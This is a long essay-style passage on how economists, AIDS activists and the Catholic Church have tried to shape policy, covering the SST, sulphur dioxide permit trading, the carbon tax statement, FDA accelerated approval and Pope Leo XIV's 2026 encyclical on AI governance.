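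In December 1970 the Senate voted 52 to 41 to remove all $290 million that the administration wanted for the year. A compromise kept the programme alive until March, when the House voted 217 to 203 against it, under a new rule that put each member's vote on record. Six days later the Senate voted 51 to 46 against restoring the money. The government had spent nearly $1 billion, and no American SST had flown.

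### Who stopped the SST?

Historians disagree about why the supersonic airliner programme ended. Suisman, in *The Great Boomdoggle*, considers the sonic boom the key to the campaigners' victory. Horwitch, in *Clipped Wings*, stresses that protest alone did not stop the programme, which also had serious technical and managerial weaknesses. The case history concludes that Congress acted mainly because it had other priorities for the money, and that expert testimony about the plane's poor economics was decisive.

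In 1974, Bell sent questionnaires to nearly 400 current and former members of Congress. Among those who had turned against the SST, more gave economic reasons than environmental ones, but even the plane's supporters tended to credit environmentalists with its defeat. Bell concluded that neither the economic nor the environmental opponents could have won alone. His survey is useful but not decisive, because few members replied at first and they were recalling votes from at least three years earlier.

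The timing suggests that Congress could already have known most of what the economists told it. Studies had cast doubt on the plane's finances in 1963 and early 1969, and senators could read the economics panel's findings before they voted for the money in December 1969. Over the next year, environmental groups made the SST an election issue, the Vietnam War strained the budget, and the programme's annual cost more than tripled. The economists gave members who liked the plane a respectable reason to vote against it. Representative John Rhodes of Arizona, for example, hoped that the country would build one eventually but switched sides because of the expense. Other critics would have attacked the cost without the economists, but the House vote was close enough that persuading a few members could have changed the result.

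The forecasts of large sales were badly wrong. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, all with the British and French national airlines. Shurcliff's campaign also led to the FAA's ban on civilian supersonic flight over land in the early 1970s, which stood for half a century before President Trump ordered its repeal in June 2025.

### Acid rain and the permit market

Coal-fired power stations release sulphur dioxide, which forms acid rain that harms lakes and forests. In the 1980s some members of Congress wanted to make the dirtiest plants install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke. Economists had recommended a more flexible method, tradable permits, since the 1960s. The government limits the plants' total emissions, issues permits for that amount, and lets the plants buy and sell them.

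Suppose two plants each emit 200 tons a year, and the government wants to reduce the total from 400 tons to 300. Plant A can cut its emissions for $200 a ton and plant B for $600 a ton. If each must cut 50 tons, A spends $10,000 and B spends $30,000, for a total of $40,000.

Now suppose the government gives each plant 150 one-ton permits and allows trading. Plant A cuts 100 tons, which costs $20,000, and sells its 50 spare permits to plant B for $400 each. The sale covers A's costs, and B pays $20,000 instead of $30,000. The plants still emit 300 tons in total, but the cut costs half as much.

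The economics in this example does not explain why the limit should be 300 tons, so someone else has to decide how clean the air should be. Trading would still move the cuts to the cheaper plant if the government issued 200 permits or 350.

In the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, Congress set out to cut annual sulphur dioxide emissions by 10 million tons from their 1980 level. Environmental groups, north-eastern politicians and the Canadian government had pressed for large cuts throughout the 1980s, and George H. W. Bush had promised action as a presidential candidate. Economists mainly influenced how the cuts would be made. Robert Stavins directed Project 88, a study sponsored by a senator from each party, which recommended permit trading. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group that employed economists, helped the White House design the plan. Another economist, Richard Schmalensee,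 was a member of the Council of Economic Advisers when the law passed.

Schmalensee and Stavins were therefore judging a policy they had helped to promote when they wrote its history. They conclude in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (2012) that it performed well, but they attribute its low costs partly to the earlier deregulation of the railways, which also made low-sulphur coal from the western states cheaper to transport. They also think the government did the right thing for the wrong reason, because it wanted to stop acid rain but the largest benefit was fewer deaths from fine particles in the air.

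Ronald Reagan had resisted a cut, but his successor wanted one, so Congress would probably have required some cut even without the economists. That law would likely have told plants which equipment to use and been more expensive. The promise of lower costs may also have made the 10-million-ton target easier to accept, so the economists may have indirectly affected the size of the cut. Court decisions and new regulations had led to the market's collapse by the time Schmalensee and Stavins wrote, but other rules continued to limit the pollution.

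### The 2019 carbon tax statement

A carbon tax makes polluters pay for each ton of carbon dioxide, which gives those who can cut emissions cheaply a reason to do so. In January 2019 the Climate Leadership Council, a coalition of energy companies, environmental groups and economists whose members included many Republicans, published a statement calling for one. *The Most Equitable Climate Solution* (Laursen, 2019) reported that the first signatories included 27 Nobel laureates, 15 former chairs of the Council of Economic Advisers, and four former heads of the Federal Reserve. More than 3,500 economists had signed within months, according to *Taxing Away the Problem* (Harnish, 2019).

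They asked for a tax that would rise every year and replace "cumbersome regulations", and for a matching charge on imports. The government would return all the money to Americans as equal dividends. A household that used less fuel than average would usually get back more than it had paid.

In *Leading Economists Offer 5 Carbon Tax Recommendations*, Kaufman (2019) counted three and a half of the five recommendations as basic principles of economics. Economists can show that a tax is a cheap way to cut emissions. Whether to use the revenue for equal payments to everyone, cuts in other taxes or research is partly a question of fairness, on which the signatories had no special authority.

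Congress did not pass a carbon tax. Members of the House introduced a bill for a carbon fee and dividend that month, but they had already introduced a version in 2018, and the bill never reached a floor vote. The major climate law that Congress passed in 2022 relied mainly on subsidies for clean energy, and Congress cut many of those back in 2025.

Despite economists' agreement, a carbon tax remained politically difficult because it visibly raises the price of fuel. Voters in Washington, a liberal state, had rejected carbon charges in 2016 and 2018. Janet Yellen, one of the former Federal Reserve heads who signed the economists' statement, became Treasury secretary in 2021, but the administration's climate plan did not include a carbon tax.

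### Posts, methods and public letters

Permit trading fits Hirschman and Berman's theory best, because economists worked on the details with people drafting the law. The carbon statement also fits, because thousands of signatures were not enough to bring about a carbon tax. But Yellen's experience suggests that a senior post is not enough either. Blinder (2024), an economist who served in the Clinton White House and at the Federal Reserve, describes policymaking as a place "where politics reigns supreme".

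The SST is harder to explain this way. In 1969 a member of the Council of Economic Advisers took part in a review that Nixon overruled, and in 1970 public statements by economists helped the opposition win. The outside critics benefited from work done inside the government, because Representative Henry Reuss had forced the release of the first review. They also had an easier task than the economists who signed the carbon statement. Congress could stop the SST by refusing to fund it for one year, and the plane was already in trouble. A carbon tax would have required a new law and imposed a cost on nearly every voter. The economists who issued a statement on AI in July 2026 face a similar difficulty wherever they want new laws.

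Economists' methods can affect policy in ways that their letters do not. From 2010, federal agencies used a standard estimate of the damage done by each ton of carbon dioxide when they weighed the costs and benefits of new rules. Economists had thus brought a price on carbon into regulation without a vote in Congress, although companies did not pay it as a tax. In 2025, however, the Trump administration told agencies to stop using the estimate wherever the law allowed.

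Critics object that such methods also narrow the questions governments ask. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Did Economists Move Democrats to the Right*, Berman argues that reasoning based on choice, incentives and cost-effectiveness came to limit the policies that officials, especially Democrats, considered. Berman and Hirschman add that cost-benefit analysis makes the costs of a regulation more visible, while effects that can't be quantified may drop out of the debate. LPE Project's *When It Comes to the History of Economics* criticises economists in government for treating efficiency as a goal in itself and second-guessing experts in other fields.

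In the permit example, it is efficient for plant B to buy permits and cut nothing, but the people downwind still breathe the same air. The economists' case against the SST had a similar gap. If the forecasts had shown a healthy profit, the same reasoning would have supported the plane unless someone had also counted the harm its noise would do to the people below.

In the SST debate, though, economists did not crowd out other concerns. They challenged the government's optimistic figures on jobs and trade, while Shurcliff's league kept objecting to the noise. The risk of narrowing the debate is greater when an agency must judge every proposal by one method, because people with other concerns then have to express them in that method's terms or leave them out.

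## AIDS activists and the rules for testing drugs

Most of the AIDS activists who challenged American drug trials in the late 1980s had to teach themselves the science first, whereas the economists who opposed the supersonic airliner already had the training to challenge the government's figures. Within four years of the activists' largest protest, some of them sat on the committees that planned government trials, and regulators had adopted a faster way of approving drugs. The main scholarly account, *Impure Science* (Epstein, 1996), draws on the sociologist Steven Epstein's interviews with activists, researchers and officials. It treats the activists as people who helped to produce medical knowledge, not just as a pressure group.

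### How a drug trial works

Since 1962, American law has required companies to prove not only that a drug is safe but also that it works. The FDA usually asks for three phases of trials in people. The first looks for side effects and a suitable dose, the second tests whether the drug works, and the third gathers more evidence in a larger group. In the 1980s the process typically took six to eight years, and most people with AIDS did not live that long.

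In a controlled trial, researchers divide patients into groups at random. One group gets the new drug, and the other gets an existing treatment or a *placebo*, a pill with no active ingredient. If neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting which, the trial is "double-blind", and any large difference between the groups probably comes from the drug. In one trial of AZT, the first approved AIDS drug, 36 people on the placebo developed AIDS, compared with 14 on AZT.

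Researchers could learn this only by waiting for people to fall ill. A *surrogate endpoint* is a measurement that stands in for the result patients care about, as blood pressure does for heart disease. The obvious candidate in AIDS was the number of CD4 cells, the immune cells that decline as the disease advances. A drug can raise the count long before anyone can tell whether patients are living longer, but it may also do so without extending their lives.

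### The 1988 protest and the Treatment and Data Committee

The AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, or ACT UP, began in New York in early 1987, around the time the FDA approved AZT. Many patients could not tolerate the drug, and it cost as much as $800 a month, according to The Nation's *AIDS Movement Seizes Control*. Patients' other options were to join a trial, seek an untested drug through an official programme, or buy one on the underground market.

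On 11 October 1988, about 1,500 activists protested at the FDA's headquarters in Rockville, Maryland, according to the ACT UP Oral History Project's *Seize Control of the FDA*. Some lay on the ground under mock tombstones, one of which read "I got the placebo. R.I.P." Police arrested 176 people, according to the David Wojnarowicz Foundation, named after an artist who was among those arrested.

The organisers had given the demonstrators a handbook of more than forty pages on drug law and the approval process. According to WETA's *In 1988, ACT UP Demonstrators Occupied the FDA Headquarters to Demand Action* (2025), the activists wanted earlier access to drugs that had proved safe and were likely to work in theory, and trials that compared new drugs with other treatments instead of placebos. When activists met FDA officials two weeks later, they picked a few priorities from a list of about forty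 demands.

The Treatment and Data Committee of ACT UP's New York chapter did much of this technical work. Iris Long, who had spent 20 years as a pharmaceutical chemist, taught the newcomers. Mark Harrington, who was writing film scripts, stayed up one night listing every word he needed to understand, and the list grew into a 50-page glossary for other members. Activists often started with the written plan for one trial, then learned the biology of the virus and how the agencies worked in order to understand it. They could read journals and attend scientific conferences, whereas much of the evidence about frontier AI stays inside companies.

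The activists took time to become competent. Douglas Richman, a virologist, recalled that Harrington's first talk was so inaccurate that he would have punished a medical student for it. Richman later considered Harrington a sophisticated and important contributor.

### The rules they challenged

Activists first attacked the use of placebos, which they considered unethical in trials for a fatal disease. A second AZT trial, in people with no symptoms, gave 428 participants a placebo and was expected to last several years. Doctors were shocked to learn that participants could not take medicine to prevent a pneumonia common in people with AIDS.

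Activists also objected to the entry criteria for trials. Researchers wanted "clean" data, so they excluded people who had abnormal laboratory results or had taken other drugs. At one New York site, researchers screened 150 people with AIDS for trials of the drug ddI and found only three eligible. Terry Sutton, a San Francisco activist, was going blind from an eye infection but could not join a trial because he had already tried a different drug. His roommate was putting off treatment so that he would still qualify for a better trial later.

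Black and Latino people made up 42 per cent of adult AIDS patients but 20 per cent of participants in the main federal trials. Researchers seldom recruited people who injected drugs, expecting them to miss appointments, and often excluded women who might become pregnant. Activists said this was unfair, and also bad science, because doctors would later prescribe the trial drugs to everyone.

In *The Construction of Lay Expertise*, Epstein (1995) argues that activists gained credibility in four ways. They combined ethical and scientific arguments, learned the language of medicine, established themselves as the voice of patients, and took sides in disputes that experts were already having. The argument over clean data was one such dispute. In 1983 Alvan Feinstein, a Yale authority on clinical trials, had contrasted "fastidious" researchers, who wanted uniform groups of patients, with "pragmatic"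 ones, who wanted trials to resemble ordinary medical practice.

Some government statisticians leaned towards the pragmatic side. Susan Ellenberg, the chief statistician for the federal AIDS trials, picked up ACT UP's research agenda at a conference in Montreal in June 1989. She disagreed with much of it but found many points sensible, and invited activists to join her working group. Her colleague David Byar argued that patients in a properly randomised trial could take other medicines without spoiling the statistics. The activists changed their minds too. Jim Eigo, a member of the Treatment and Data Committee with a background in the arts, came to accept that a short trial with a placebo was sometimes the best way to answer an important question.

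### Why researchers needed their cooperation

The activists' strongest source of leverage was that drug trials need patients. In the first AZT trial, some participants pooled their pills so that everyone would get at least some of the drug. Others opened the capsules and tasted them, because AZT was bitter and the placebo was sweet. After the manufacturer made the placebo bitter too, patients took their pills to chemists for analysis.

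This kind of cheating can hide a drug's benefit. Suppose 20 per cent of untreated patients fall ill during a trial, compared with 10 per cent of those who take the drug. If half the placebo group secretly takes the drug, that group's illness rate falls to 15 per cent and the difference shrinks from ten percentage points to five. Researchers would then need about three and a half times as many patients to detect the difference as reliably.

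Martin Delaney, who ran a San Francisco group called Project Inform, told a meeting of infectious disease specialists in 1988 that restricting access to drugs ruined trials, because it filled them with desperate people who cheated or dropped out. Researchers' main argument for the restrictions was that nobody would join a trial if patients could get the drug elsewhere. Blood tests suggested that cheating was less common than rumoured, but trials did struggle to recruit, and activists often knew which ones patients would join.

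Anthony Fauci, who directed the government's AIDS research, came to agree with Delaney. In June 1989 he backed "parallel track", a plan by Eigo and other New York activists to give promising drugs to people who could not take part in the trials. Activists and doctors had also begun running their own trials. That year the FDA approved an inhaled drug against the pneumonia, its first approval based only on data from such community trials.

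In May 1990 a thousand people protested at the NIH, and police arrested 82. After a year-long campaign by activists, Fauci opened the meetings of the AIDS trials network and gave 22 community representatives regular seats on its committees, over the objections of many researchers. In October 1990 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published two articles, one by Byar and other statisticians and one by a leading AIDS researcher, that called for broader entry criteria for trials. The statisticians also wanted patients' organisations to help plan trials.

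### Accelerated approval and who deserves the credit

In July 1991 an FDA advisory committee voted five to two in favour of ddI, relying largely on CD4 counts. In April 1992 the FDA announced a general policy called *accelerated approval*. It allowed a company to sell a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate endpoint, provided that the company then ran further trials to confirm the benefit. If those trials failed, the FDA could withdraw the drug. That June the FDA used the policy to approve another drug, ddC, for use with AZT.

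The FDA announced a plan to widen access to unapproved drugs in March 1987, the month ACT UP began. In July 1988 it let patients import small quantities for their own use. Ten days after ACT UP's 1988 protest, it published rules that could shorten testing for life-threatening diseases, but a deregulation task force under Vice-President George H. W. Bush had asked for those rules earlier. These events complicate the account in United in Anger, a study guide to a film about ACT UP, which describes accelerated approval as a direct response to the group's concerns, voiced most powerfully at the protest.

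Conservatives had wanted faster approval for years. The Heritage Foundation and the *Wall Street Journal* attacked the FDA for keeping useful drugs off the market, and some conservatives hoped to repeal the 1962 requirement to prove that drugs work. Activists proposed the version of conditional approval that became the 1992 policy, and a White House council on deregulation quickly endorsed it. Drug companies stood to gain because they could charge for a drug much sooner. Even some activists in New York feared that the policy would make good data harder to collect.

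The FDA would therefore probably have sped up approvals in some form even without ACT UP. Britain offers a rough comparison. It had a smaller epidemic and less vocal activists, and its government refused to license ddI on surrogate evidence. But British doctors were also more sceptical of new treatments in general, so activism cannot explain the whole difference.

Activists deserve more credit for changing the trials themselves, since deregulators had little interest in who could join a trial or who sat on its committees. Cancer researchers already used many of the methods activists wanted, and statisticians had recommended some of them for years, but AIDS researchers had not adopted them. Activists made it harder for researchers to ignore that advice.

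### Did the faster route let weak drugs through?

By 1993 the evidence for judging drugs by CD4 counts looked much worse. Concorde, a large British, Irish and French trial, compared starting AZT early with waiting for symptoms. Early treatment raised CD4 counts, but 92 per cent of patients treated early were alive after three years, compared with 93 per cent of those who waited. A trial of AZT and ddC together also found higher counts but no significant overall benefit. Thirty-nine per cent of patients on the combination became seriously ill or died, compared with 42 per cent of those on AZT alone.

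Some of the activists who had pushed for speed now asked for better evidence. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group (TAG), a New York organization that Harrington and others had formed after leaving ACT UP, warned that accelerated approval might reward companies for producing more mediocre drugs like AZT. It also complained that some companies were not running the required follow-up trials.

The policy had its greatest success with protease inhibitors, which block a different step in the virus's reproduction. The FDA began approving these drugs under the policy in late 1995. By then researchers could measure the amount of virus in the blood, which proved a better surrogate than CD4 counts. Combinations that included the new drugs helped cut the American death rate from HIV by almost half between 1996 and 1997.

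Accelerated approval later became a common route for cancer drugs, where its record is mixed. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, writing in *JAMA* in 2024, examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA had approved this way between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, follow-up trials had shown that only 20 of them, or 43 per cent, helped patients live longer or better. The FDA had given full approval to 29, so at least nine received it without that evidence. Companies had withdrawn ten, and seven were still unresolved. Drugs without proof of benefit may still work, but patients had been taking some of them for years without knowing whether they did.

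The health department's inspector general found in 2022 that 104 of the 278 drug applications approved this way since 1992 had incomplete follow-up trials, and that about a third of those 104 had a trial running late. The best-known dispute concerned Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug made by Biogen, one of the companies that had set up in Cambridge. The FDA approved it in 2021 because it cleared a protein from the brain, although the agency's advisers had found too little evidence that it helped patients. Biogen discontinued the drug in 2024.

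In December 2022 Congress let the FDA require that a follow-up trial be under way before approval, made it easier to withdraw a drug that failed, and required companies to report their progress every six months. These changes addressed much of TAG's complaint about late trials, 28 years after the group made it, but left open how good a surrogate must be.

### Did the trained activists still represent patients?

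The activists who joined the committees were not typical of people with AIDS. In a survey of 413 members of ACT UP's New York chapter, 80 per cent were men, 78 per cent were white, and most did not have the virus. Michelle Roland, a San Francisco activist, later told Epstein that she had only ever represented activists, not people with AIDS.

Learning the science widened the gap between activists who could follow a technical meeting and the many others who sat silently at the back. Epstein calls them "lay expert" and "lay lay" activists, terms he borrows from another scholar, Gilbert Elbaz. In 1990 ACT UP's San Francisco chapter split, largely between people who wanted to concentrate on getting drugs and people who also wanted to fight inequality in health care. In New York, some women in the group struggled to get meetings with officials whom the men saw regularly. They proposed a six-month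 halt to all such meetings, and soon afterwards the core of the Treatment and Data Committee left to form the Treatment Action Group (TAG).

The new committee seats brought in women, people of colour and people with haemophilia, but many of them had never seen a clinical trial and had to catch up with people who had studied the subject for years. They also disagreed with one another. Members of ACT UP's women's caucus, most of them white, denounced a plan to test whether AZT could stop pregnant women from passing on the virus, because they thought the trial put the foetus before the woman. Several African-American women who were helping to run the study denounced the caucus members in turn. In 1994 the trial found that AZT cut the share of infected babies from more than a quarter to 8 per cent, one of the drug's clearest successes.

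Epstein finds little or no evidence that the activists who worked inside the system were co-opted in any fundamental sense. They did move closer to the researchers' outlook, trusting controlled trials more and alternative remedies less. Their training probably contributed to this, as did the disappointing results of the drugs they had fought for. At an FDA meeting in September 1994, where TAG pressed for better evidence, activists from the Midwest and the South said that activists in New York and San Francisco did not speak for them on access to drugs. TAG may have understood the data better, but patients who disagreed with it could not vote on its leaders.

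## The Catholic Church and AI, 2020 to 2026

AIDS activists had bargaining power because researchers needed patients for their trials. AI companies need nothing comparable from the Catholic Church, but the Church has about 1.4 billion members and runs thousands of hospitals and many more schools. Unlike any other religious body, it also has a central government, the Holy See, that can sign treaties and has diplomatic relations with more than 180 states. Since 2020 two popes have used this position to address first the companies that build AI, then governments, and finally the public.

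### From the Rome Call to an encyclical

On 28 February 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's institute for bioethics, signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics together with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and an Italian government minister. The signatories committed to six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. They also supported new regulation of technologies that could threaten human rights, such as facial recognition. The Call did not provide for inspections or penalties. Cisco, the networking equipment maker, signed in 2024.

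Microsoft gave up little by signing, because the Call's principles match almost one for one the six that Microsoft had published in 2018. IBM, Microsoft and Amazon all restricted facial recognition soon afterwards, in June 2020, but the protests over George Floyd's murder explain their decisions better than the Rome Call does. IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition, and announced this in a letter to Congress about racial justice two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered Floyd. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until there was a national law. Amazon, which had not signed the Call, suspended police use of its system in the same week as IBM's announcement.

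Pope Francis spoke about AI in June 2024, when he became the first pope to address a summit of the G7, a group of large, wealthy democracies. He called AI both fascinating and frightening, and said that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. He asked the leaders to reconsider autonomous weapons and ultimately ban them. In their joint statement, the leaders called only for a framework for the "responsible" military use of AI.

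In January 2025 two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et Nova*, a long note on how AI differs from human intelligence. It warned that AI could strip workers of their skills and subject them to automated surveillance, and it acknowledged some researchers' fear that the technology might threaten humanity's survival. According to the commentary *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading*, it also called for regulatory decisions to be spread across several levels of society. That same month, rules on AI took effect in Vatican City, the only territory where a pope can legislate.

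Francis died in April 2025. His successor, the American Leo XIV, told the cardinals two days after his election that he had chosen his name partly because of AI. Leo XIII had responded to the Industrial Revolution in 1891 with *Rerum Novarum*, an encyclical on the condition of workers. Leo XIV signed his first encyclical on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, and released it ten days later at the event where Christopher Olah spoke. An encyclical carries much more authority in the Church than a note from Vatican departments.

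### What Leo argues about power

Pope Leo's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) covers war, truth, work and the environment as well as regulation, and runs to 42,300 words by the count in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Pope's Mandate on AI Is a Moral Safeguard for Our Times*. Leo begins his case on governance by noting that power has shifted to private firms, which now direct much of the development that governments once led. A pope could try to influence nuclear weapons policy by writing to a few heads of state, but unelected people make most of the decisions about frontier AI.

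He then rejects the idea that technology is neutral until somebody uses it. Before any employer buys a program that ranks job applicants, for example, its designers have already decided which past employees count as successes, which data to collect, and whether it is worse to reject a good candidate or accept a bad one. Even a well-intentioned employer inherits those choices. Leo concludes that people are responsible for a system's design as well as its use, and that they may have to reject some uses of technology altogether.

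Leo then turns to *alignment*, the technical work of making an AI system act on the values its developers intend. He considers this insufficient if only a few people choose the values. Even a model that followed its developer's instructions perfectly could impose one company's view of a good life on hundreds of millions of users, so better engineering would not remove the objection. The argument resembles Robert Dahl's case against leaving nuclear policy to experts, though Dahl drew a conclusion about democracy, while Leo takes his remedy from Catholic social teaching.

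That remedy is *subsidiarity*. Pope Pius XI gave the principle its classic form in 1931, when he wrote that a larger body should help smaller ones and take over only what they cannot do themselves. Catholic teaching uses the term "intermediary bodies" for the families, unions, professional associations, local communities and churches that stand between the individual and the state. Leo wants these bodies to share in overseeing AI, so that neither companies nor governments control it alone.

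Subsidiarity supports local control over many uses of AI and international control over the most capable systems. A school's teachers and parents can decide whether pupils should use an AI tutor, and a hospital's staff can judge whether a diagnostic system suits their patients. None of them can examine how a company on another continent trained the underlying model, and neither can most national governments. But intermediary bodies have little influence at the international level, where the most important decisions would be made, and Leo does not provide a detailed plan for giving them more.

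Leo XIV also argues that a slower pace can be the responsible choice, though he does not reject AI. His September address to scientists, *To the Members of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences* (Leo XIV, 2026), lists better diagnosis of disease, stronger food and energy systems and new discoveries about the universe among AI's possible benefits. A slower pace would delay those benefits, so his position is easiest to defend for systems whose effects nobody can yet predict. In October he said that a reliable system that serves people is worth more than an extraordinarily powerful one that nobody can adequately foresee or control.

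### What "disarming" AI means

The encyclical's best-known demand is that people "disarm" AI, which Leo means partly in the literal sense. He opposes weapons that select and kill people without effective human control, and he wants informed, accountable humans to keep making decisions about life, liberty and the use of force.

He also uses the word more broadly. At the launch, he compared AI to nuclear energy, which the Church wants used for everyone's benefit and never as a weapon. The Holy See Press Office's *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) records him asking for AI to be freed from thinking that makes it a tool of "domination, exclusion and death". In this sense, a program that denies people health care or jobs because of prejudiced data also needs disarming, and presumably so does a race in which companies or countries treat AI mainly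 as a way to defeat their rivals.

The broad meaning attracts attention, as Leo said he intended, but it makes the demand harder to turn into policy. Negotiators could not easily verify that a country had given up a logic of domination, whereas they can define an autonomous weapon and count the states that ban it. The American bishops' 1983 letter on nuclear weapons was more specific, but it did not change American policy either.

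### The passages on work

*Rerum Novarum* defended workers' right to form associations and said that wages should support a worker who lives frugally. Later popes built on it. John Paul II wrote in 1981 that people matter more than capital, and that work is one of the ways they develop as human beings. On this view, a government that replaced all the income workers lost to automation would solve only part of the problem.

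Leo applies this tradition to AI. He writes that these systems have no experiences and no body, and do not know from the inside what love, work, friendship or responsibility means. He writes that justice now includes access to the benefits of innovation, such as medical care, knowledge, tools and opportunities. At the launch he said that nobody should be reduced to productivity or cognitive performance. An employer would be doing this by judging staff only on how their output compares with a machine's.

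Leo XIII's 1891 encyclical, *Rerum Novarum*, shows how Church teaching can slowly influence legislation. John Ryan, an American priest and economist, based his 1906 book *A Living Wage* partly on the encyclical. He then helped draft Minnesota's minimum wage law, which passed in 1913, 22 years after the encyclical. The encyclical's influence on the law is traceable but probably wasn't decisive. Massachusetts had passed a minimum wage law the year before, and several other states passed theirs in the same year as Minnesota, with support from many reformers outside the Church. In Europe, the encyclical encouraged Catholic trade unions and political parties, which had members and votes.

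### What has followed since May 2026

The Vatican's most concrete step has been to create a commission to coordinate its own work on AI. Leo approved the commission on 3 May, and *Rescriptum ex Audientia Sanctissimi* (Czerny, 2026) sets out its terms. Its members come from four Vatican departments and three pontifical academies. They are to cooperate and exchange information, including on how the Holy See itself uses AI, but have no authority over companies. The Vatican department for human development, headed by Cardinal Michael Czerny, coordinates the commission for its first year.

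The commission's members first met on 17 June and discussed listing the Church's existing projects, writing guidelines for the Holy See and perhaps opening a website (Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, *The Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence Meets for the First Time*, 2026). Almost six months later, Czerny said they were "just getting started". They meet about once a month, and he now hopes to propose guidelines for local churches as well (InfoVaticana, *Czerny, sobre la comisión vaticana de IA*, 2026). The Secretariat of State, which runs the Vatican's diplomacy, attends only as an observer.

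Catholic hospitals, schools and universities buy a great deal of software. The guidelines could give the Church influence over suppliers if dioceses agreed to buy only from those that met certain conditions, such as independent testing or limits on monitoring staff. Czerny has so far described a more modest aim, which is to help administrators, priests and the faithful use AI well.

On 30 October Leo addressed a meeting of AI researchers and other experts at the Vatican. In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026), he said that the future of AI depends on human choices, and that machines are tools, so granting them rights or legal personality could hide who is responsible for harm. He also said that people must never hand certain decisions over to machines and that the benefits of AI must reach those most in need. His last point, which he called perhaps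 the most urgent, was that the world already knows many of the right principles but lacks institutions to apply them.

He described those institutions in general terms, asking for shared standards, independent oversight and clear accountability, so that people could examine and challenge decisions about AI. Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026) quotes him adding that harm should bring "appropriate remedies". This is a shift from the Rome Call, whose signatories agreed on principles and left each company to apply them. Leo's request is harder to act on than the religious leaders' 1980 letter on genetic engineering, because he was asking for bodies that do not exist and that no single government could create. The 1980 letter went to one president, who could pass its request to a commission with staff and a budget.

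Leo's most specific diplomatic request was that states meeting in Geneva in November take concrete steps towards banning lethal autonomous weapons. The Holy See can take part in those talks because it belongs to the conventional weapons treaty under which they are held. But the treaty's members decide by consensus, so one military power can block a ban. Even a successful ban would be hard to credit to Leo's encyclical, because the Holy See had been asking for restrictions on such weapons for about a decade before it, and many governments and campaign groups wanted them too.

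Other claims of influence have the same problem. In June, as a new international scientific panel prepared to report, a Vatican diplomat called for a "rigorous assessment" of AI (Catholic Culture, *Vatican diplomat calls for ‘rigorous assessment’ of AI*), but the UN had set up the panel in 2025. David Scheffer, a former American ambassador for war crimes issues, wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that the encyclical closely echoes established principles of international law. That may make the encyclical easier for governments to accept, but it also means that a government following the same principles might not have got them from the Pope.

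Public support for the encyclical has been easier to find than practical results. McLellan, in *Bill Gates and Silicon Valley congressman latest to endorse pope's AI encyclical*, reported that it was still winning support among technology leaders and politicians three months after its release. A week later Hengesbaugh, who advises companies on data law, suggested in *Thought for the week* that it might strengthen calls for protections on privacy, labour and transparency. There is little sign so far of a law, company policy or treaty text that exists because of it. Six months is a short time for any of these, so their absence is stronger evidence about the encyclical's immediate effect than about its eventual one.

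### Other faiths

Other religious bodies have mostly issued statements, though some have joined the Catholic initiative. Jewish and Muslim representatives signed the Rome Call in January 2023. Justin Welby, then Archbishop of Canterbury, signed in 2024. That July, leaders from several Asian religions signed in Hiroshima, which was chosen for its connection with the atomic bomb. These signatures made the Call less Catholic but added no means of enforcing it.

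American evangelicals had started earlier, in 2019, when a group convened by the Southern Baptists' policy arm published a statement of principles that accepted AI as a tool but denied that anyone could hand moral responsibility to it. The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, passed a resolution on AI in 2023. That same year, the World Council of Churches, which brings together Protestant, Anglican and Orthodox churches, warned about the unregulated development of AI. In 2024 the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints issued principles for its own use of AI, much as the Vatican commission now plans to do.

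The two evangelical leaders who wrote to President Trump in 2025 had more direct access to political power than most of these groups, because evangelical voters are an important part of his coalition. Few other religious statements on AI have had comparable voter support behind them. Anthropic's dialogues with religious groups gave some traditions access to a developer, but the company set the terms.

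### Do papal letters change public opinion?

The best evidence comes from *Laudato Si'*, Francis's June 2015 encyclical calling for action on climate change. Researchers surveyed Americans before and after its release.

In *The Francis Effect*, Maibach, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015) found signs that the Pope had influenced Americans' views on global warming. They surveyed the same national panel in the spring and autumn of 2015. Between the two surveys, the share of Americans who thought global warming was happening rose by 4 percentage points, and the share of Catholics by 10. The share who were worried about it rose by 8 points among all Americans and 11 among Catholics. Asked directly about the Pope, 17 per cent of Americans and 35 per cent of Catholics said he had influenced their views.

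The same people answered both surveys, so the change was not simply due to a different sample. But the study had no comparison group of people who had missed the news about the Pope. Between the two surveys, Francis also visited the United States and spoke about climate change at the White House, and governments were preparing for the Paris climate conference. People are also poor judges of what changed their minds. The Catholic figures are less precise than the national ones because only about a fifth of American adults are Catholic.

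Li, Hilgard and colleagues (2016) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?*. They surveyed 1,381 people nationally shortly before the encyclical's release and another 1,374 shortly afterwards, including more than 700 Catholics in total. Only 22.5 per cent of respondents had heard of the encyclical, and having heard of it was not linked to greater concern about climate change overall. Liberals who had heard of it were more concerned than those who had not, while the reverse was true of conservatives. Conservative Catholics who knew of it also tended to consider the Pope less credible on climate change.

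This looks like a backlash, in which people who felt torn between their party and their Pope resolved the conflict by trusting the Pope less. But people who follow politics closely are more likely to hear about an encyclical and also tend to hold more partisan views, so some of the gap may have existed before the encyclical.

Francis himself appears to have lost support in the United States over the climate letter. In Gallup's polling, 59 per cent of Americans viewed him favourably in July 2015, down from 76 per cent in early 2014. Among conservatives the figure fell from 72 to 45 per cent. His criticism of capitalism probably contributed to the fall as well.

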